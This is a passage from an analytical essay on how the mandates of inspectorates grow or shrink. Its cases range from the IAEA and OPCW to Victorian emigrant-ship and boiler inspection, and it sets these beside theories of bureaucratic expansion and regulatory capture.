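The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must also declare such things as uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. They now check whether the declaration is complete as well as accurate.

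This is a much larger task, but it is not mandate creep, because governments negotiated the text openly, the board approved it, and it binds only countries that agree to it. More than 140 have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only during two periods, the second ending in 2021.

The IAEA's use of intelligence expanded less formally, because the agency needed no new treaty to read material that governments gave it. In 1993 it showed its board American satellite pictures to support its demand for a special inspection in North Korea. Later, many of its questions about Iran's past weapons research came from documents that other governments had supplied, including papers that Israeli agents took from an Iranian archive in 2018.

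UNSCOM's problem was information leaving the inspectorate, whereas the risk here is that a government can direct inspectors towards its enemies by choosing what information to send in. Inspectors can limit this risk by testing what they receive, and the IAEA has done so even when the answer was unwelcome. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents passed on by the United States about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

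### Iran's dispute with the IAEA

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The next month, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

Iran also accuses the IAEA of writing one-sided reports. A foreign ministry spokesman complained in November 2026 that the agency had admitted the attacks disrupted its work but would not name them as the main cause. Iran's envoy to the agency argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Some Iranian media have accused the IAEA of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed.

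These accusations clearly serve Iran, which can keep its uranium out of sight as long as inspectors stay away. After UNSCOM, Iran's interest in making them is not enough reason to dismiss them. But American officials confirmed the main charge about UNSCOM within days, and nobody has independently confirmed the charge about the scientists. Iran's security concern is easier to believe and does not depend on misconduct by inspectors. The IAEA reports to its member states, including the United States, so an accurate report on where Iran keeps its centrifuges could help one government choose targets even if it reassures another.

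In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, Reuters). Iran also has not let inspectors see an enrichment plant in Isfahan that it declared in 2025.

Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. The agency does not know where this material is and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years.

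The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran has been at war again since 28 February 2026. Its deputy foreign minister says inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* ("Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful in the inspectors' absence"). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has asked Iran for gradual steps instead.

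The IAEA has had wider powers for three decades and can ask Iran far more questions than it could ask Iraq in 1990, but it still cannot enter a site if the government refuses.

### The OPCW and the question of blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Its main task was to check that countries destroyed their stockpiles. During Syria's civil war it also investigated reports of gas attacks, but it was authorised to determine only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them (UN News, 2018).

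In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the armed group Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mechanism's renewal in November 2017, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*.

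Supporters of attribution took the matter to the OPCW's conference of member states because no country has a veto there. In June 2018, three months after the nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Britain proposed that the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The conference rejected five amendments, then approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists China, India, Iran and South Africa among the countries that joined Russia and Syria in voting against it.

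The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires OPCW staff to try to identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack in Syria if the organisation's fact-finders conclude that the attack happened or probably happened, unless the earlier mechanism has already reported on it. Elsewhere, the OPCW's head may offer experts to help identify perpetrators if the country where the attack may have happened is investigating and asks for help.

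In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of Russia's delegation objected that the Convention gave no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame, so members would have to amend the treaty to add it. He also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power.

Supporters replied that attribution was already within the OPCW's technical remit and that no amendment was necessary. Johnson (2018), in *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW Special Conference of the States Parties*, made this case on Britain's behalf, adding that with the joint mechanism gone, no international body was identifying the attackers in Syria. The decision relies on the conference's general power to decide matters within the Convention's scope. It also cites a passage under which inspectors investigating alleged use must report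 any information that might identify the origin of the weapons.

Russia's second argument is weaker than its first, because naming an attacker is different from punishing one. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the OPCW's head at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, said the organization would pass its findings to other bodies to act on. The first argument has some merit, since tracing a chemical's origin is not quite the same as blaming an air force. But a single country can defeat an amendment to the Convention by voting against it, so if members had sought an amendment, as Russia wanted, Russia or Syria could have blocked the change alone.

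Some of the doubters had concerns beyond protecting Syria. India voted against the decision, but its embassy in the Netherlands published a statement accepting attribution if it stayed strictly within the Convention. Malaysia called the decision a "rushed job". The 82 votes in favour were a large majority of those cast but came from fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members.

The OPCW's members openly voted to widen its mandate, so its new task was not mandate creep. But the vote differed from one in a national parliament, where the losing side accepts that the majority may make law. States usually expect a treaty to bind them only to what they agreed to when they joined, and Russia denied that the majority had any right to decide.

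The dispute then moved to the 2019 budget, which included money for attribution. The OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to 5 in favor, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the required two-thirds of its 41 seats. The full conference later passed the budget by 99 votes to 27.

Russia had also tried to spy on the OPCW itself, whereas the United States had spied through UNSCOM. In April 2018, according to the Dutch government, Russian military intelligence officers parked near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch agents stopped them and sent them out of the country. An inspectorate can lose information this way even if it shares nothing improperly.

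The OPCW's attribution team began work in June 2019 and published its fifth report in January 2026. It has blamed Islamic State for one attack and the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's former president, for six, by the count of the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). In the latest report, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The gas injured 35 people named in the report and affected dozens more, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service.

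Assad's government had called an earlier OPCW finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The new authorities began to cooperate with the OPCW after Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from chemical weapons stocks that Assad had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs show that Assad's government was hiding chemical weapons while it accused the inspectors of lying. They do not prove who carried out any particular attack, and the new government has its own reasons to blame the old one.

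In November 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to go further and identify who is responsible for using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine's investigation had found that Russian forces were using riot-control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids. OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards.

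Russia will probably reject whatever the OPCW finds. That same month it again failed to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Its envoy complained that countries with the same military interests now hold more than a third of the seats. He has an obvious motive for saying so, but Russia's absence from the council will make it easier for him to call a finding against Russia biased, even if the evidence is good.

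## What makes an inspectorate's mandate grow?

The OPCW's mandate grew because governments outside it won a vote. A mandate can also grow from within, because an inspectorate's own staff keep finding problems that the law does not let them fix. The historian Oliver MacDonagh built a general model on this idea in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958) to explain how Victorian Britain came to have so many inspectors. The model runs roughly as follows.

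1. Somebody exposes an evil that the public finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a law against it.
2. The law does little good, so the government appoints officers to enforce it.
3. The officers see every day what the law misses. They report the gaps and ask for new clauses, stronger powers and a central office.
4. After several rounds of this, they stop expecting any single Act to solve the problem and come to see regulation as permanent work.
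5. They ask for discretion to make and adjust detailed rules themselves, and they get it.

MacDonagh thought this process ran "beyond the control or comprehension of anyone in particular". Parliament voted for every Act but never on the overall expansion, so the process is close to the definition of mandate creep.

### The Passenger Acts

MacDonagh's main example was the emigrant trade to North America. Most of the ships had brought timber, cotton or potash to Britain and carried emigrants on the way back instead of sailing without cargo. A shipowner had little reason to treat passengers well, since he would never see them again.

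An Act of 1828 allowed ships three passengers for every four tons of burden, and required 50 gallons of water and 50 pounds of breadstuffs for each passenger. Parliament left enforcement to customs officers, and by 1831 those at Belfast had inspected no ships. In 1833 the Colonial Office posted a naval lieutenant named Low to Liverpool, and other ports soon had officers too.

Low sent about 30 reports in his first year and a half. At the time, passengers had to bring their own food, and many brought too little. Low wanted the ships to supply it, and estimated that this would add only thirty shillings to the fare, according to MacDonagh's *Emigration and the State, 1833–55* (1955). An Act of 1842, passed two years after Low died, required seven pounds of food a week for each passenger. It also named the emigration officers for the first time as responsible for carrying out the law, and set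 out their powers.

Emigration from Ireland rose from about 50,000 a year in the early 1840s to more than 200,000 in 1847, during the famine, and epidemics spread on the ships, as MacDonagh's *The regulation of the emigrant traffic from the United Kingdom 1842-55* (1954) describes. Parliament had passed six more Acts by 1855, and that year's Act had 103 clauses, compared with seven in the 1828 Act.

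The corps that enforced all this never had more than about 30 members. A proper inspection of an average ship took an estimated three to four hours even under the 1842 rules, and the Treasury kept pressing for savings. In 1849 the government issued rules for keeping order among emigrants at sea, but gave nobody on board the authority to enforce them. The officers probably had less time for each ship even though their formal mandate had grown enormously.

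### Objections to MacDonagh

If the model is right, inspectors should ask for new powers in their reports before anyone else does, and the next Act should include what they asked for. The food rule fits this prediction well, but the model explains the early history less well.

Dunkley (1980), in *Emigration and the State, 1803–1842*, objected that MacDonagh made the process look internally driven when much of the pressure came from outside. A. C. Buchanan, a merchant in the trade between Londonderry and North America, had much influence on the 1828 Act, though he had wanted a stricter limit on passenger numbers than it set. People in Quebec complained about the sick and destitute emigrants landing there, and in 1832 cholera killed a tenth of the city's population. Liverpool had to support emigrants whom dishonest brokers had stranded there, and its mayor wrote to the government three times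 before Low arrived.

Senior officials were not eager to expand their role either. When the government set up a commission to oversee emigration in 1840, its seven closely printed pages of instructions mentioned the protection of emigrants once. The commissioners soon turned down a request from Liverpool for more staff. But Dunkley also notes that the officers at the ports drove the commissioners to propose more sweeping measures in 1842 than they had intended, as MacDonagh would predict. Buchanan is hard to place on either side, because he later became the government's agent at Quebec and kept asking for stricter laws.

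Parris (1960) replied in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* that MacDonagh had ignored the unconscious influence of ideas. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers had argued for decades that the state should use inspectors to prevent harm. An official could pick up that idea without reading Bentham, and then propose inspectors as common sense. This is plausible but hard to test, because an unconscious influence leaves no written record.

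Parris accepted the part of the model that matters most for mandate creep. He agreed that inspectors "played a leading role in legislation, including the development of their own powers" (quoted in Bartrip, *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, 1982).

### The steam boilers that nobody inspected

Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* examines a reform that did not happen, a kind that historians of reform tend not to study. Recorded boiler explosions in Britain killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. From 1863 to 1868, they caused more deaths than there were passenger deaths on the whole railway network. Some boilers sat under factories full of workers, and a 12-year-old boy was in charge of one.

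Under MacDonagh's model, government inspectors should have followed. Instead, a group of Manchester steam users founded their own inspection association in 1855, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association could only advise its members. By 1870, such private bodies inspected fewer than one boiler in five. When MPs proposed state inspection, the private inspectors and insurers lobbied against it. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility, and in 1864 the Board protested that the matter was "rather one of police than of trade regulation".

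When Parliament finally acted in 1882, deaths were already falling, and it only gave the Board of Trade power to investigate boiler explosions. In its annual reports, the Board described the accidents but suggested little further reform and didn't ask for more power. In 1890, Parliament extended the investigations to more kinds of boiler but still required no inspections.

No case can contradict MacDonagh's model if conditions count as intolerable only when reform follows. Jenifer Hart had already raised this objection, which applies to anyone who defends the model by saying that boiler explosions had not become intolerable. She was right about this, though she was not a neutral critic. Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, calls her attack on MacDonagh and other "Tory" historians vitriolic.

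The boiler case weakens the first half of the model more than the second. Scandals do not reliably lead to the appointment of inspectors, and an industry that sets up its own scheme early can keep inspectors out for decades. Once inspectors are in the field, their reports can lead to further legislation, provided someone in central government wants to read them.

### Crises

MacDonagh's process is slow, but some mandates grow in a few weeks. A disaster dominates the news, ministers need to show that they are acting, and officials bring out existing proposals. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The window closes quickly, so people who want a new power have good reason to ask for a broad one while they can. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American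 government grew during wars and depressions and shrank only part of the way back afterwards, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

A law passed soon after a disaster is weak evidence for this account, because disasters also reveal real gaps. Better evidence is a power that would not have prevented the disaster, or one that an agency had sought for years without success. The British disclosure law of December 2001 partly fits this description, since it was not limited to terrorism.

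Crises also explain less of the growth in mandates than they seem to. The horse-meat scandal led to the FSA's crime unit, but the unit's officers waited ten years for search powers. After a boiler explosion killed 16 people at Batley, in Yorkshire, the Home Secretary told MPs only that legislation needed "careful consideration".

### Layering

Once a minister has decided to act, adding a clause to an existing inspectorate's mandate is cheaper and quicker than creating a new body. The inspectorate already has a statute, a budget, offices and trained staff, and its inspectors may already visit the right premises. Each addition also makes the next one easier, because a body that already handles five subjects looks like the obvious choice for a sixth.

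James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), expect "layering", in which people add new rules to old ones, where defenders of the old rules can block their removal but not additions to them. They expect "conversion", in which the rules stay in place but people use them for new ends, where those defenders are weak and officials have wide discretion over how to apply the rules. Conversion is the more likely route to mandate creep because it may leave only a memorandum, whereas layering usually leaves a public record in an amended law.

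Governments pass over existing bodies often enough that low cost cannot be the whole explanation. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress founded the Transportation Security Administration to run airport screening rather than give the job to the FAA, which already oversaw the airlines' screeners. In Britain, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. Only the second case is layering, but in both the body closest to the problem lost the work. An existing inspectorate probably has to be free of blame for the failure, as well as cheap, before a minister will expand its mandate.

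### Why regulators want bigger sticks

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) makes a respectable argument for giving inspectors more powers, one that does not depend on scandals or ambition. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Inspectors start at the wide base by persuading firms to comply. If a firm will not listen, they move up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the narrow top they suspend or revoke its licence. They move back down when the firm cooperates. Most firms should stay near the base because they know inspectors can use the harsher penalties.

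The threat has to be credible, though, and a drastic sanction often is not. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

cost of complying < chance of the sanction × cost of the sanction.

Suppose a machine guard costs £10,000, and the inspector's only sanction is to close the factory, which would cost the firm £5 million. Closing a factory over one guard would cause an outcry, so she might do it in one case in a thousand. The firm's expected loss is £5,000, so it leaves the machine unguarded. If she can also impose a £50,000 fine, and does so in half of such cases, the expected loss is £25,000 and the firm buys the guard.

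Ayres and Braithwaite's theory therefore gives an inspectorate a reason to ask for severe powers if it has only mild ones, and for intermediate powers if it has only severe ones. Both requests may be sound. But there is nearly always a good case for adding another level of sanction, and the theory gives a legislature little help in deciding when an inspectorate has enough.

The inspectorate need not hold the top sanction itself. It can refer the worst cases to the police, as the FSA long did, and the threat will work if the police take them up. The theory is also about sanctions against firms that an inspector deals with repeatedly, so it does not justify watching people covertly or collecting information for detectives. If the theory explains why an inspectorate gained a new sanction, compliance should then improve more among the affected firms than among similar firms that the change did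 not affect. If it does not, the inspectorate has grown for some other reason.

### Information that somebody else wants

An inspectorate can become useful to the police without intending to. The imaginary lift inspectorate answered one police request and eventually kept its logs longer to suit the police. An investigator can ask for a file more easily than get a warrant, and refusing seems unreasonable when the crime is serious. Agreeing then sets a precedent for less serious cases.

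An inspectorate will disclose its records on request only if they identify people or reveal something else of value, the law permits disclosure or leaves it unclear, and the official who receives the request has more to lose by refusing than by agreeing. Inspectors who withhold a file may read in the newspaper that a murderer went free, but they will seldom hear again about a file they hand over.

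A rise in requests for an inspectorate's information would be only modest evidence of creep, since crime may have risen too. Stronger evidence would be requests that came to cover less serious offences, or an inspectorate that changed what it collected to suit the people asking. A count of requests would also miss cases where an intelligence service doesn't ask, as with the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's cameras.

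### What officials want for themselves

Many people assume that officials like power. The economist William Niskanen made this idea precise in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He supposed that the head of an agency tries to make its budget as large as possible, because salary, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. The agency is the only supplier of its service and knows the true costs better than the legislature does, so it can present one large package for the legislature to accept or reject.

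Suppose an inspectorate carries out Q hundred inspections a year, with benefits of 100Q − Q² and costs of 20Q + Q², both in thousands of pounds. Each extra inspection brings less benefit because inspectors visit the most dangerous sites first. The net benefit is 80Q − 2Q², which is greatest at Q = 20, when 2,000 inspections cost £800,000 and bring benefits of £1.6 million. The official in Niskanen's model keeps expanding the agency until its benefits only just cover its costs. This happens at Q = 40, when both are £2.4 million. The inspectorate is then twice the ideal size, and the public gains nothing from it overall.

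Critics soon doubted that officials want budgets for their own sake. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office to a large one full of routine work, and are happy to hand the routine work to others. Niskanen's theory is also hard to apply to mandate creep, because an official who wants more money can get it by doing more of the same inspections, and has no particular need for new subjects, police powers or access to telephone records.

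The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), found that agencies often turn down growth. He argued that their leaders care most about autonomy, meaning a clear task with few rivals and few outsiders who can interfere. A new task may bring money, but it may also bring enemies, divide the staff or put the agency in competition with another. Wilson's best-known example is the FBI, which under J. Edgar Hoover stayed out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because Hoover feared the work would corrupt his agents. The quarrel over boilers fits Wilson's account well, as do the English ambulance trusts that asked to give up their access to communications data.

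Daniel Carpenter's work on reputation helps explain why agencies accept some tasks and refuse others. His *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its abilities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. The agency became famous for protecting the public, and in 1962 Congress gave it the power to demand proof that a drug was effective, in addition to proof that it was safe.

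An earlier book by Carpenter, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), shows how an agency's reputation can lead it towards policing. In the late nineteenth century the US Post Office allied itself with moral reformers, and its inspectors, who had mostly dealt with theft and bad accounts, began policing the mail for obscene literature and lotteries. The reformers admired the inspectors for this work and defended the department in Congress.

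The three theories disagree most clearly when somebody offers an inspectorate a well-funded task that will make it unpopular with the firms or people it depends on. Niskanen's official would take the task, Wilson's would usually refuse it, and Carpenter's would decide based on which audience mattered most. Researchers could learn a lot from such offers, but refusals rarely reach the public record unless somebody keeps the letters, as happened with the boilers. Studies that look only at the tasks agencies accepted will therefore make officials seem more eager for new tasks than they are.

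### When one step leads to the next

People who oppose a modest new power often say that it will lead to a worse one. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined this argument in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He asked when a decision that someone might welcome makes other people more likely to later make a decision that they would oppose, and concluded that this depends on what the first decision changes.

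Equipment bought for an inspectorate may lower the cost of giving other agencies new powers. Suppose card readers for a city's lift machine rooms cost £2 million, and some councillors think that letting the police see who went in and out would be worth £300,000. They would not buy the readers for that purpose alone. But once the lift inspectorate has bought them, sending the logs to the police costs perhaps £50,000, and the same councillors vote in favour without having changed their minds about crime or privacy. If most councillors object to police access on principle, however, the lower cost makes no difference, and buying the readers will not lead to police access.

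A law that people ignore can have a similar effect. Some voters would accept either no law or one that works, but dislike one that everybody ignores. Once a weak law passes, these voters support inspectors and searches. Volokh called this an enforcement need. It gives a political reason for the second step in MacDonagh's model, where a failed law leads to enforcement officers instead of repeal.

The first step can also change what people think is normal. Many voters have no firm view on whether food inspectors should search houses, and take the existing law as a guide to what is reasonable. Judges and legislators like to treat similar cases alike, so a body that wants a power can point to another that already has it. The FSA could make this argument because the Gangmasters authority could already search premises after an arrest. Small changes also attract little attention. If a government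 lowers a numerical limit, such as the amount of training compute above which a rule covers an AI model, by a little each year, it may never face the debate that one large cut would provoke.

None of this makes a second step inevitable. A first step can satisfy the people demanding more, or split them. Trade unions had wanted compulsory tests for the men who tended boilers, but their MPs settled for the 1882 Act, which didn't require them, and their later bills all failed. A first step can also include a limit that makes the next one harder, such as a rule that logs must stay in the building. To show a slippery slope, one has to argue that the second decision would have been less likely without the first. Their order alone doesn't show this, since the same public mood may have produced both.

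### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms usually operate at once, and with enough effort a reader can fit almost any inspectorate's history to one of them. The table lists the conditions each mechanism requires and an observation that would count against it in a particular case.

| Mechanism | Conditions it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report gaps and ask for powers (MacDonagh) | Inspectors already in the field, and a central office that acts on their reports | Outsiders made the demands first, or inspectors reported gaps and asked for nothing |
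| Crisis | Public attention, and a proposal ready to use | The new power came many years later, or dealt only with the cause of the disaster |
| Layering | An existing body with suitable staff and no blame for the failure | The government founded a new body although a suitable one existed |
| Escalating sanctions (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Firms that ignore mild measures, and no credible threat from another body | Firms already complied, or the new sanction did not change their behaviour |
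| Requests for information | Records of value to others, a legal route, and officials who find it hard to refuse | Officials refused requests, or the same narrow uses continued for years |
| Budget-seeking (Niskanen) | One supplier, and a legislature that cannot check its costs | The agency turned down a funded task |
| Protecting autonomy (Wilson), which usually slows growth | Leaders free to refuse, and a task that brings rivals or critics | The agency sought such a task |
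| Reputation (Carpenter) | An audience whose support matters to the agency | The agency took a task that damaged its standing with that audience |
| Slippery slope (Volokh) | A first step that makes the second cheaper, or changes how undecided people see it | The second step was just as likely where nobody had taken the first |

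## How often do inspectorates drift, and how often do they weaken instead?

A list of famous cases cannot show how often mandates grow, because historians and journalists tend to write about scandals and reforms. Hardly anybody writes about an inspectorate that did the same narrow job for fifty years.

Suppose a country has 200 inspectorates, of which 20 drift. Writers cover 16 of those 20, because drift makes a good story, but only 9 of the 180 that stayed narrow. Somebody who read all 25 accounts would find drift in 64% of them, although the true rate is 10%. The relation is

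odds of drift among published cases = true odds × how many times likelier writers are to cover a body that drifted.

The last number in this example is 16. Nobody knows the corresponding number for real inspectorates, so we can't tell from the published cases whether drift is rare or common.

The literature can also undercount drift, because it omits cases that nobody exposed. If Koops is right, creep is hard to notice by definition. The public learned about the antennas in UNSCOM's cameras only because people talked to a reporter.

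### What the existing counts measure

The nearest thing to a census is Rory Van Loo's *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), which covers the 19 American federal agencies that have more than 1,000 employees and mainly enforce laws against businesses. Van Loo traced the laws that let each agency collect non-public information from firms it does not suspect of wrongdoing, either by visiting them or by requiring reports. He then counted staff, using figures up to the end of 2016, and filled gaps with interviews.

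Sixteen of the 19 agencies had strong powers to enter premises and to collect records. The Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could collect records but not inspect, and the National Labor Relations Board could do little of either. In 11 agencies, inspectors, examiners and similar staff outnumbered lawyers by more than five to one. Some counts are rough. The Federal Reserve, for instance, does not publish its number of examiners, so Van Loo estimated it from the Boston branch.

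He concludes that Congress has steadily expanded these powers since the Civil War, often after a crisis. Bank examiners had broad powers almost from the start, but food and drug inspectors took a century to catch up. In 1902, after contaminated vaccines killed several children, Congress let inspectors enter vaccine makers' premises. They gained access to drug companies' files only in the 1960s, and to comparable records at food companies in 2011.

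Inspectorates' powers often grow, at least in this group, but that is not the same as mandate creep. Congress voted for these laws, and most of them let officials examine a firm's premises and papers, which is an inspector's ordinary work. Van Loo did not measure how often agencies pass information to the police. He cites a list on which the Environmental Protection Agency had 202 full-time staff who carried firearms and the FDA had 183, but he did not trace how the agencies came to have armed staff.

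His sample also favours agencies that grew, because it includes only those that were large in the 2010s. So it leaves out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed in 1985, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which closed in 1995.

A table of statutory powers would also miss changes in how an agency uses them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, at first sent enforcement lawyers on routine examinations. Banks complained, the bureau's ombudsman warned that the lawyers would discourage frank discussion, and the bureau stopped sending them in 2013. In February 2025 its acting director ordered staff to stop examining firms altogether.

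No study appears to have tracked mandates across a representative sample of agencies, but political scientists have measured how often agencies survive. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that about 62% of the agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. Part of the difference arises because Kaufman's method missed every agency that both began and ended between his two dates.

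### British inspectors who lost, or never arrived

Bartrip's *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* questions how much Victorian inspectors achieved. Historians used to treat them as a great force for reform, and W. L. Burn called the period "the age of the inspector". There were few inspectors. In 1833 Parliament appointed four for all the textile mills in the United Kingdom.

Inspectors who tried to enforce a rule could also end up with a weaker one. In the 1850s the factory inspectors began to insist that mill owners fence off overhead shafts, which could catch a worker's clothing, as the law already required. The owners formed a national association to fight them, and in 1856 Parliament relaxed the rule. In MacDonagh's model, by contrast, inspectors report gaps in the law and get new powers.

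Britain never set up a government inspectorate for steam boilers. When a boiler killed people at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851, a factory inspector could only report that his authority did not cover it. Coroners held inquests, but their juries rarely understood engineering and nearly always ruled the deaths accidental. MPs introduced bills for government inspection in 1869 and 1870 but withdrew both.

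A select committee then considered five proposals, four of which would have made inspection compulsory. Bartrip reports that it rejected those four, partly because it feared owners would take less care if somebody else inspected their boilers. The committee's chairman sat on the governing committee of the Manchester steam users' inspection association, and nine members represented Lancashire, where much of the private inspection business was based. The industry had enough influence to prevent an inspectorate from being created, so it did not need to capture one.

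Private inspectors could not shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of one insurance company told the committee that his company could only refuse to renew the policy, and that some boilers it rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. But deaths fell after about 1870 even though the number of boilers was rising fast. Stronger steel, better construction and private inspection probably all helped, so it is hard to say how many lives government inspectors would have saved by then.

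### Capture, delegation and two American disasters

An inspectorate can fail without being captured. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard for showing capture. A critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause that shift. The two best-known American examples meet only part of this standard.

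The Minerals Management Service, founded in 1982, collected royalties from offshore oil companies and inspected their rigs. By 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In 1991 it had proposed requiring companies to run formal safety management programmes, but it left them voluntary for almost two decades. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, and that one inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

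On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Its crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the disaster, federal rules did not require the test or say how to interpret it. The commission also found that inspectors relied on company staff to explain the technology they inspected.

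Christopher Carrigan's *Captured by Disaster?* (2013) doubts that this was capture. He argues that the agency favoured production because politicians and the public wanted oil and the revenue from it, so the industry had no need to corrupt anyone. His explanation seems right for the shortage of inspectors, since Congress controlled the budget. The gifts are better evidence of capture, but nobody has shown that they affected the well that exploded. After the explosion, the Interior Department split the agency into three and, according to Van Loo, doubled the number of offshore inspectors.

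The FAA had plenty of staff by comparison. Van Loo counted 4,388 people in monitoring jobs there at about the time it was certifying Boeing's 737 MAX. But the law lets the FAA delegate technical checks to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

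The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency.

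Delegation made the FAA dependent on Boeing for knowledge about Boeing's aircraft. Delegation was also official policy, and Congress had told the agency to make fuller use of it weeks before the first crash. If Boeing deceived the FAA, the agency was at least partly a victim rather than a willing servant. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA took back responsibility for approving each new MAX for flight. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that responsibility to Boeing.

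### American workplaces and their inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and state agencies oversee most American workplaces. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, publishes a yearly count of their inspectors. For the 2025 fiscal year, it counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. With that many inspectors, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace it oversees once, up from 84 years in 1991.

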